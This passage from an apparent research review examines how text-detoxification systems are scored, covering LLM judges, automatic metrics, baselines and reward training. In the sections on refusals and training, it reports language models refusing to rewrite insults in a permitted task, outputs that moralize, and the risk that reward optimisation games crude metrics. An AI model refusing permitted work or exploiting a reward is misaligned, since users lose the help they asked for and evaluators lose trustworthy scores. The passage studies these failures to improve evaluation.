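XCOMET-lite favors the references because it compares each one with itself, and without it they would have lost in more languages. Multiplying the averages of only the judge's two scores puts MetaDetox ahead of the references in all nine older languages. The references' lead over MetaDetox in the nine-language average, 0.822 against 0.812, therefore comes from XCOMET-lite, the only factor the LLM did not judge.

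Dementieva and colleagues take these results as a sign of how good modern models have become, particularly in well-resourced languages. Human ratings from 2024 support this in English and Spanish, where raters also preferred at least one system to the references. In 2022, Russian raters also accepted the meaning of the references less often than they accepted the meaning of rewrites from two fine-tuned models. The judge's figure of 84% for the Russian references is close to the raters' 82%, although the test sentences differ.

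Other evidence points to the judge. The 2025 mT0 baseline is a model that team SmurfCat built for TextDetox 2024. In that year's human ratings, none of the 18 systems rated in every language, including SmurfCat's, beat the Russian references. The judge nevertheless scores the mT0 model above those references, at 0.809 against 0.783, because it rates 91% of the model's rewrites as preserving the original meaning. The comparison is only suggestive, because people rated just 100 sentences and the baseline may not choose among candidate rewrites as SmurfCat's system did.

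The strongest reason to doubt the judge is its results on Hebrew. It marks 42% of the Hebrew reference rewrites as failing to preserve the original meaning, although people had corrected or reviewed every one and their task included checking for this. The judge's training data contained no Hebrew ratings, and the organisers had none to test it with.

The judge's scores also suggest that in Hebrew it mostly rewards closeness to the source. Across the 20 Hebrew systems, its meaning score has a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the automatic similarity score, compared with −0.17 in English. Some of the Hebrew correlation is legitimate, because weak systems both lose meaning and move away from the source. But a judge that relied on closeness would give the Hebrew references especially low scores, because their similarity score of 0.848 implies an average cosine similarity to the sources of 0.62,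 the lowest in any of the 15 languages.

The Hebrew texts may also be part of the cause. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes them as a mix of explicit insults, political disapproval and partisan hate speech. When an insult is itself the political claim, a milder version can change the meaning, and a strict judge could reasonably reject it. This might explain some of the 42%, but the judge accepted 91% of the best system's rewrites of the same sentences. Hebrew speakers could settle the question by rating a hundred references and a hundred of that system's rewrites without knowing which were which.

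Good systems probably explain the English and Spanish results, while a poor judge probably explains most of the Hebrew result. Either could explain the Russian and Ukrainian results.

### Effects of the prompt, the scale and the model

An evaluator setting up a judge has to choose a model, a rating scale and the wording of the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested how these choices affect toxicity ratings. They had Grok 4.1 write sentences of varying toxicity and asked 15 people to rate each sentence from 1 to 7. They then created 120 judges by combining ten models, four scales and three levels of prompt detail, and had each judge rate 521 sentences.

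Most judges came close to the human average. Converted to the seven-point scale, their mean ratings were off by 0.16 points on average. Two classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, underrated toxicity by 1.03 and 0.82 points. This result adds to the evidence that LLMs judge toxicity better than classifiers do. Most of the LLM judges are newer than the models in the detoxification studies.

The rating scale mattered most, and changing it alone could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. The main cause was a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated texts as too toxic, probably because 0 suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. Without that scale, judges differed by only 0.07 points on average. Detailed prompts with examples also cut the average error in the mean rating from 0.21 to 0.12 points.

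A shift in scores that affects all systems equally would not change their ranking. Errors on individual sentences are more worrying, and 83% of the toxicity judges were off by more than half a point per sentence on average. The sentences also covered a wide range of toxicity, but detoxified rewrites are mostly near the harmless end, where a half-point error is large compared with the differences between systems.

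No model was consistently the best. GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten models with four combinations of prompt and scale, but as low as ninth with two others. Each model also tended to rate either too high or too low. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore recommend combining two or three models. Averaging three reduced the deviation from human toxicity ratings by 35%.

Their second experiment is relevant to yes-or-no questions about meaning. The same ten models were given the right answers to difficult exam questions and judged whether other answers were correct. They were 96.5% accurate on average but differed widely in leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency was 81% with the shortest prompts and 52% with the longest. Setting the models to reason less before the verdict affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

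Leniency can change a pass rate a great deal even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose 80 of 100 rewrites keep their meaning. A judge that makes ten errors, all false acceptances, passes 90 rewrites, while one that makes ten errors, all false rejections, passes 70. Developers should measure both kinds of error on a rated sample before relying on a judge's pass rate.

### Preference for text written by language models

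A judge may also favor its own writing or that of related models. In the exam experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a judge from the same company, was extremely lenient. With every prompt, at least 96.6% of its errors were wrong answers that it accepted. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this leniency may be related to self-preference, but a judge that was lenient toward every model's answers would produce similar results.

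The judge is a Llama model, but the 2025 leaderboards show no clear sign that it favors Llama-based systems. SomethingAwful, which prompted Llama 3.1, comes 17th in the nine-language average under both the metrics and the judge. In English it rises from 16th under the metrics to eighth under the judge, but o3-mini, a model from a different company, rises further.

A general preference for LLM writing is harder to rule out. Most prompted models gain under the judge in English, but they also gained with human raters in 2024, and the judge learned from those ratings. This preference cannot explain the Hebrew result, since the Hebrew references began as LLM drafts. To separate bias from quality, researchers would need to have the judge compare pairs of rewrites that people rate as equally good, one by a person and one by a model.

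### Languages with little data

The organisers tuned the judge on human ratings in nine languages but used it to score rewrites in 15. They had no human ratings to train it on or check it against in the other six (Italian, French, Hebrew, Hinglish, Japanese and Tatar), so its accuracy in those languages is untested.

Even ratings in the right language may not be enough to make a judge reliable. In Amharic, the judge accepted the meaning of 96% of ducanhhbtt's rewrites. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* reports that the team checked 150 Amharic rewrites itself and found roughly 30% ungrammatical or meaningless. Some of the ungrammatical ones may still have conveyed the message, and the paper doesn't report how well the checkers knew Amharic. But the judge overestimated the system if even a third of the faulty rewrites had lost their meaning, since that would be about 10% of the sample and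 the judge rejected only 4%.

Researchers on other tasks take similar risks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. Of 650 papers that mention LLM judges, only 33 use them in multilingual settings or for languages with little data, and one of those deals with style transfer. Most studies rely on a single judge. According to the survey, a judge's verdicts can depend on the language of the prompt, and judges often overestimate performance in languages with little data. Protasov and colleagues use English prompts and examples whatever the language of the rewrites.

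### Changing models and refusals

A company can change or withdraw a model that researchers reach only through its servers. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* raises this concern about closed models, although its own best judge, GPT-4, is one of them. If a later evaluation gives a different score, researchers can't tell whether the rewrites or the judge changed. The tuned Llama avoids this problem because anyone can download it and run the same version again. With a closed model, evaluators should at least record the exact version and keep a fixed set of rated rewrites, so they can retest the judge before each use.

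A judge may also refuse to rate a toxic text, or reply with a warning instead of one of the allowed answers. Neither Dementieva and colleagues nor Protasov and colleagues report how often this happened. In the Italian results of 2025, the toxicity score of the team sky.Duan is "nan" ("not a number"), although the team has a joint score of 0.822. A refusal could have caused this, but so could an empty rewrite or a programming error.

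Dropping the refused items would inflate a system's score, because a judge is most likely to refuse the rewrites that are still toxic. Suppose 60 of a system's 600 rewrites are toxic and the judge refuses to rate half of them. Of the 570 rewrites left, 540 would be clean, giving a pass rate of about 95% instead of 90%. Evaluators should publish the number of refusals for each system and have people rate those items.

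## Bad rewrites that score well

A rewrite can fail at its task and still get a respectable joint score (J). The TextDetox 2025 results show how large the problem is, because Dementieva and colleagues published every component score for the copy, deletion and back-translation baselines in all 15 languages. Each cell in this table gives J from the automatic metrics, then J from the LLM judge. The last column gives the scores for GPT-4 with a basic prompt.

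| | Copy | Deletion | Back-translation | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine older languages | 0.475 / 0.432 | 0.536 / 0.558 | 0.481 / 0.458 | 0.637 / 0.715 |
| Six new languages | 0.482 / 0.429 | 0.510 / 0.525 | 0.342 / 0.254 | 0.579 / 0.662 |
| English | 0.353 / 0.370 | 0.473 / 0.453 | 0.684 / 0.743 | 0.708 / 0.858 |
| Amharic | 0.461 / 0.380 | 0.461 / 0.499 | 0.265 / 0.425 | 0.412 / 0.482 |
| Ukrainian | 0.442 / 0.455 | 0.581 / 0.577 | 0.498 / 0.256 | 0.747 / 0.723 |
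| Tatar | 0.510 / 0.421 | 0.573 / 0.521 | 0.254 / 0.054 | 0.468 / 0.438 |

An unchanged toxic sentence should score close to 0 as a detoxified rewrite, but both scorers give it at least 0.35 in every language.

### Copying the source

A copy earns its marks from similarity and fluency. In Amharic, this is enough to beat GPT-4 on the automatic metrics:

| Amharic | Fluency | Similarity | Non-toxicity | J | Judge: meaning | Judge: toxicity | Judge: J |
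|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.760 | 0.810 | 0.730 | 0.461 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.380 |
| GPT-4 | 0.740 | 0.780 | 0.699 | 0.412 | 0.995 | 0.662 | 0.482 |
| MetaDetox | 0.678 | 0.727 | 0.814 | 0.415 | 0.997 | 0.928 | 0.626 |

GPT-4 scores lower than an unchanged copy of the input on every automatic component, even non-toxicity. The toxicity classifier is only slightly better than chance in Amharic and gives many unchanged sentences the top score. A system therefore gains little by removing an insult and loses points for similarity and fluency when it changes the wording. Only four of the other 19 systems beat the copy.

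The judge reverses the order, but GPT-4 still appears to have done badly. The judge scores equal toxicity as 0.5, so an average of 0.662 means that between 34% and 68% of GPT-4's rewrites were no less toxic than their sources. MetaDetox is a clearer example of the metrics failing. According to the judge, at least 86% of its Amharic rewrites were less toxic and nearly all kept their meaning, yet the automatic metrics rank it below a program that leaves the text unchanged.

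The half mark for "equally toxic" also explains the copy's scores under the judge. In English, its J is 0.739 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.37, where 0.739 is the fluency score from XCOMET-lite. The copy's J is always about half its fluency score, so it reaches 0.479 in German, where XCOMET-lite gives the source sentences 0.959. The copy beats back-translation in nine of the 15 languages.

At least one team, SVATS, seems to have submitted the input unchanged in Amharic, where all its scores are identical to the copy baseline's under both scorers. It ranked joint fifth of 20 under the automatic metrics, ahead of the two teams that led the overall ranking, but joint 18th under the judge. A team that cannot handle a language may therefore do better on the automatic leaderboard by returning the input than by trying to rewrite it.

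### Deleting the toxic words

Sometimes deletion is the best edit. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, give the example of "right f\*\*\*ing now", which their system shortened to "right now". The swear word only added force, and the grammar did not depend on it. Deleting "idiot" from "My boss is an idiot", by contrast, breaks the sentence and removes its point.

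Deletion can also leave a fluent insult. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the sentence "You're a f\*\*\*ing waste of space" in two ways. When told to change only the marked harmful words, it produced "You're a waste of space." When free to rewrite the whole sentence, it produced "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." Of 31 raters, 25 preferred the freer version and four preferred the narrow edit.

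Across Park's 60 English sentences, the freer version won 39 times and the narrow edit 15 times, with no clear winner for the other six. This is some evidence that people don't generally prefer small changes. The narrow edit won 14 to 13 on the sentences that Park classed as strongly toxic, but lost 26 to 1 on the milder ones. The study used one model, and nobody validated the two classes independently, so the difference between them may not hold elsewhere.

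The TextDetox deletion baseline gets similar English scores from the embedding-based scorer (0.473) and the judge (0.453), but for different reasons. Its embedding similarity of 0.882 is higher than any team's because deletion keeps most of the words. The judge finds the meaning preserved in only 76.8% of the rewrites, the lowest share of any English system, but gives them more credit than the other scorer does for reducing toxicity. Both calculations use the same low fluency score of 0.663. With a fluency score of 0.9, typical of the better English systems, deletion would get about 0.62 from the judge.

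In some languages, the word list is so short that deletion changes very little. The Japanese list has 328 entries, and the judge gives the deletion baseline 0.501 for toxicity and 1.0 for meaning, so deletion must have left nearly every sentence unchanged.

### Harmless, fluent and wrong

Back-translation usually removes the toxicity but often loses the meaning too. In Ukrainian, its rewrites have an average similarity score of 0.708, but the judge accepts the meaning of only 30.8% of them. J falls from 0.498 to 0.256, which moves back-translation from above the copy to well below it. The judge is strict in Ukrainian and also rejects 16% of the human references, but strictness alone probably doesn't explain why it rejects 69% of the back-translations.

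Embedding similarity does not capture much of this damage because sentences with different meanings still score well above 0. Good Ukrainian systems average about 0.91. If the back-translations that the judge accepted also averaged 0.91, the rejected ones must have averaged about 0.62. A harmless, fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can therefore still get more than half of the maximum score.

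Meaning can also disappear without any translation, as in these examples from Park, Lai-Lopez and colleagues and *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*:

| Failure | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism reversed | "That was a dumb comment" | "That was a thoughtful comment" |
| Target lost | "You're a b\*\*\*h and you know it" | "You know it." |
| Target changed | "Mi perra" (my dog) | "Mi novia" (my girlfriend) |
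| Accusation invented | "worthless scum like you" | "People like you can't keep vandalizing it." |
| Claim replaced | "New Zealanders are a pack of c\*\*\*s" | "New Zealanders need to get a mention" |

The GemDetox paper prints the Spanish rewrite because the system missed a regional insult later in the sentence. The rewrite also changes what the sentence is about, which is arguably worse. The original seems to be about a real dog taking its stuffed toy, and the system probably replaced "perra" because the word can also mean "b\*\*\*h".

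A toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag a sentence about a thoughtful comment, and a fluency classifier should not flag it either. Only the similarity score can detect that the meaning has been reversed, and it may drop very little when one word out of eight or nine changes. Deleting a word can also reverse the meaning. "He knows f\*\*k all about it" means that he knows nothing, but without the swear word it becomes "He knows all about it."

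Lai-Lopez and colleagues also report that their system sometimes produced generic text such as "Please be kind", whatever the input. The system passed each rewrite to a toxicity classifier and tried again if the estimated probability of toxicity was above 0.5. A bland sentence can easily pass this check even if it has no connection to the source. Some outputs contained a fragment of the system's own instructions about toxic words.

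"Please be kind" also moralizes, and few published evaluations count this kind of addition. The closest example in Park's study starts from the accusation "You're a liar and a fraud." The freer rewrite expresses concern, suggests a misunderstanding and proposes that "it would be beneficial for us to clarify the situation." The narrow edit keeps the accusation in a milder form, and raters preferred it by 23 to 8. The team that built the Hebrew data for TextDetox 2025 anticipated a similar problem and included unsolicited advice among the bad examples in its prompt.

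Advice added to a rewrite is non-toxic and usually fluent, so it can lower only the similarity score. The drop may be small if the rewrite also repeats most of the source. A separate question about new content, like the one in *AraDetox*, would detect the added advice more directly.

### Good paraphrases that score badly

The same similarity score can describe a system that loses the meaning and one that expresses it in new words. The German results of TextDetox 2025 include a striking example:

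| German | Embedding similarity | Meaning accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.941 | 98.5% |
| Back-translation | 0.741 | 55.8% |
| SomethingAwful (prompted Llama 3.1) | 0.736 | 85.3% |
| o3-mini | 0.731 | 88.0% |

Back-translation scores slightly higher than o3-mini on embedding similarity, but according to the judge it loses the meaning almost four times as often. Any threshold on the average similarity score that accepts o3-mini would also accept back-translation.

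People can also prefer the rewrite of a sentence that is less similar to the source. Park's raters saw both the version that calls the dumb comment "thoughtful" and "Next time, consider your words more carefully." The second shares almost no words with the source but keeps the rebuke, and raters preferred it by 26 to 4.

Park also shows how easily an evaluator can change the winner by adjusting a formula. For 30 of the sentences, Park calculated

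Q = λ × (reduction in toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity

with toxicity from Perspective and similarity from BERTScore. With all the weight on similarity (λ = 0), the narrow edit won on 26 of the 30 sentences. With all the weight on toxicity (λ = 1), it won on seven. The lead changed hands somewhere between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, and nothing in the formula indicates which value is right.

The LLM judges in this study matched the overall human preference for the freer rewrite, but they hardly agreed with people about which sentences were exceptions. GPT-4o chose the freer rewrite for 42 of the 60 sentences and GPT-4o-mini for 46. Their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini. Both are older models, and newer ones may do better.

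### Refusals

A language model asked to rewrite an insult may reply "I can't help with that." The usual measures would treat this reply as follows, if the reference is "What is this about?":

| Measure | Score for the refusal |
|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier, or judge comparing it with the source | close to 1 |
| Grammar classifier trained on CoLA | close to 1 |
| chrF formula, three-character sequences | 0.07 |
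| Embedding similarity | low, but usually above 0 |
| Yes-or-no question about meaning | 0 |

The refusal gets a joint score (J) of 0 if a person or an LLM judge correctly answers the question about meaning. With embedding similarity and a grammar classifier, it scores above 0. If its similarity to the source is 0.2, its J is about 0.2, while a copy of the source that the toxicity classifier labels as toxic gets 0. The chrF factor in TextDetox 2024 would have reduced the refusal's score to about 0.01.

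How researchers count refusals can change a result a great deal. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, tested several models on the 671 ParaDetox test sentences. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with five examples, refused 213 of them. The researchers gave each refusal 0 for non-toxicity, which also makes its J 0, but left refusals out of the averages for similarity and fluency. These are the joint scores that three ways of counting would give the same model:

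| Treatment of refusals | J |
|---|---|
| Failures, as Yu and colleagues count them | 0.375 |
| Excluded from the average | 0.549 |
| Scored like any other output, with a similarity of 0.2 | 0.438 |

Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for J, because the user gets no rewrite, but it makes the non-toxicity score misleading. The model's main weakness was that it often refused to answer, and the classifier passed about 97% of the rewrites it did produce. The reported score of 0.663 instead suggests that the model left a third of the sentences toxic.

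The TextDetox 2025 overview gives no rule for refusals by the competing systems. Without one, the automatic metrics would score a refusal like any other output, and the refusal would probably get a relative non-toxicity score of 1.

None of these counting methods credits a system for rightly refusing to rewrite a sentence that is only an insult. Evaluators could report the refusal rate, along with J for the answered sentences and J for all sentences. They could also ask people whether the sentences in a sample of refusals could have been detoxified.

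### Training on the score

Developers can make these failures more common by using the metrics to train a system or choose its output. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned each model on a fifth of the ParaDetox pairs, after removing pairs with low similarity. Each model then wrote four candidates for every toxic training sentence, and a program gave each candidate a reward:

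R = λ × NonToxic + Sim

NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the candidate is non-toxic, and Sim is the similarity between the candidate's embedding and the source's. The main experiment used λ = 5. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the four candidates from each candidate's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the four rewards. Training makes candidates with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely, and penalizes moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

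The reward is a weighted sum, so a harmless but useless answer can score highly. A refusal with a similarity of 0.2 would get about 5.2, compared with 5.8 for a good rewrite with a similarity of 0.8 and about 1 for a toxic copy. Comparing candidates within each group reduces this risk. If the other three candidates get 5.75, 5.80 and 5.85, the refusal is roughly one and a half standard deviations below the average, and training discourages it. If all four candidates are refusals, the model has almost nothing to learn from. In one experiment, the researchers applied GRPO to Llama without fine-tuning it first, and refusals fell from 278 to 99 of the 671 test sentences.

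These are the results on the ParaDetox test set:

| System | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.955 | 0.773 | 0.882 | 0.654 |
| ParaDetox model of 2022 | 0.903 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.678 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all pairs | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.931 | 0.654 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on a fifth, then GRPO | 0.960 | 0.824 | 0.884 | 0.696 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their method surpasses human references, but they report no human ratings of the rewrites. Beating the references on this version of J means little, since the much older ParaDetox model does it too. The formula compares each rewrite with its source, so people who reword more freely tend to score lower. The method's rewrites also score lower on fluency, which was not part of the reward, than those of the Llama model trained only on pairs.

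Their results on a second dataset, from *DetoxLLM*, show this advantage even more clearly. The classifier passes 97% of that dataset's reference rewrites but only 71% of those from the GRPO-trained Llama. Llama still gets the higher J, 0.513 against 0.430, because its similarity score is 0.833 and the references' is 0.449. ChatGPT wrote these references, and some may in fact stray from the original meaning. Even so, if a detoxification system leaves far more toxicity and still scores higher, evaluators should read its output before ranking it first.

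The gain on ParaDetox may still be real. The reward used a different classifier and embedding model from those used for scoring, so the system could not directly exploit errors specific to the scoring models. But two embedding models can both give higher scores to rewrites that stay close to the source, and training on one would then raise the score from the other.

Choosing the finished rewrite with the highest J, as the GemDetox team did, also inflates the score. If three candidates are equally good but their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.04 too high on average. That is more than the 0.03 gap between first and eighth place in the automatic ranking for the nine older languages.

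The formula also needs a reference. The GemDetox paper says the team used "the available reference neutral sentence", but doesn't explain which references the team had for the test sentences. A moderation tool has no reference for a new comment, so it couldn't select its rewrites this way.

The repeated classifier checks by Lai-Lopez and colleagues seem to have brought little benefit. The team started from the mT0 model that the TextDetox organisers used as a baseline. In English, they scored 0.922 for non-toxicity, against the baseline's 0.920, but 0.820 for similarity, against 0.872. The judge rated fewer of their rewrites as keeping the original meaning (92.0% against 96.5%). They had also changed the training data and the prompt, so the checks may not have caused the whole loss.

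None of these three projects had people compare the rewrites before and after optimisation, but the GemDetox team inspected 150 rewrites per language for errors. Besides the Amharic problems described earlier, it found that 6.7% of the Hinglish rewrites still contained toxicity when the source had several toxic elements. Lai-Lopez and colleagues examined only 20 outputs for each non-English language they analysed, using GPT-4o's English translations, which could hide the errors they were looking for.

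The competitions provide better evidence from human raters, but the results are mixed. Raters ranked the adversarial system last in 2022 and SmurfCat second in 2024. Optimising a metric doesn't always ruin a system, but a higher score on that metric is not enough to tell whether it has.

### Remedies

The cheapest remedy is to publish the baselines and the component scores next to J. The Amharic copy exposes a broken toxicity score at a glance, and the German components show that two systems with the same similarity score can differ greatly. An evaluator can also put J on a scale where the copy is 0 and the human references are 1:

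(J of the system − J of the copy) / (J of the references − J of the copy)

On the automatic metrics, GPT-4 gets 0.76 in English and −0.17 in Amharic. A negative value is much harder to overlook than a J of 0.412. MetaDetox gets −0.16 in Amharic on the automatic metrics but 0.68 from the judge, so at least one of the two scorers is wrong. The rescaled score is still only as reliable as the underlying metric, and a metric that underrates the references will inflate it.

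Minimum scores can stop a system from offsetting failure on one measure with success on another. For toxicity, the judge could give 0 instead of 0.5 to a rewrite that is as toxic as its source. The unchanged copy's J would then fall to about 0. MetaDetox's J of 0.626 in Amharic would stay at or above 0.58, while GPT-4's could fall from 0.482 to as low as 0.24. This change requires no new ratings, but it would unfairly penalize rewrites of harmless sources.

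A minimum for meaning is only as reliable as the meaning score. The German figures suggest that a minimum based on embeddings would reject good paraphrases along with bad translations. In AMEND, Wang sets minimums for meaning and fluency and limits repeated rewriting. In one example of unrestricted repair, the toxicity score was 0.08 after the first round but back up to 0.78 after the second. AMEND's lighter version therefore allows at most one repair, and accepts it only if the new text meets both minimums and either lowers the toxicity score or leaves fewer toxic phrases without raising the score.

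On 100 new sentences, the lighter version raised the share that passed a toxic-word check from 82% to 88%, without reducing word overlap with the references. Its joint score rose by 0.049 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.079). This supports the limits on repair more than the minimums, because the version it replaced also used minimums. The scores are automatic and rather crude, so human raters might not notice the improvement.

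Another safeguard is to score with a model that was not used in training. When Yu and colleagues raised λ from 5 to 7, the non-toxicity score from their separate scoring classifier fell from 0.960 to 0.952. They suspect that their reward classifier misses subtle toxicity that the scoring classifier detects, in which case more weight on the reward would not help. The drop amounts to only about five sentences, so it could also be chance. If a system was trained to maximise cosine similarity, an LLM judge or a small set of human ratings would be a better check on similarity than a second embedding model, which is not independent enough.

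Evaluators can test a scorer on rewrites with planted errors. In the detoxification part of the test set by Pauli and colleagues, about half of the 50 rewrites contain swapped, missing or invented information. BLEU and embedding similarity failed on this part, while a prompted Llama 3 model agreed well with people. A fuller test set could add rewrites that reverse the criticism, omit its target or add advice, along with generic pleas for kindness, refusals and unchanged copies. Each source text would also need a good paraphrase that shares few words with it. A scorer that ranks any planted failure above the good paraphrase is not ready to rank systems, and its developers can see from the type of failure what to fix.

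Park recommends reporting leftover harm separately from excessive changes, and the raters' reasons support this. When raters chose the freer rewrite, the main reason in 36% of cases was that the narrow edit left too much harm. When they chose the narrow edit, the main reason in 42% of cases was that the freer one changed too much. Both problems lower J, but a developer would fix them in opposite ways.
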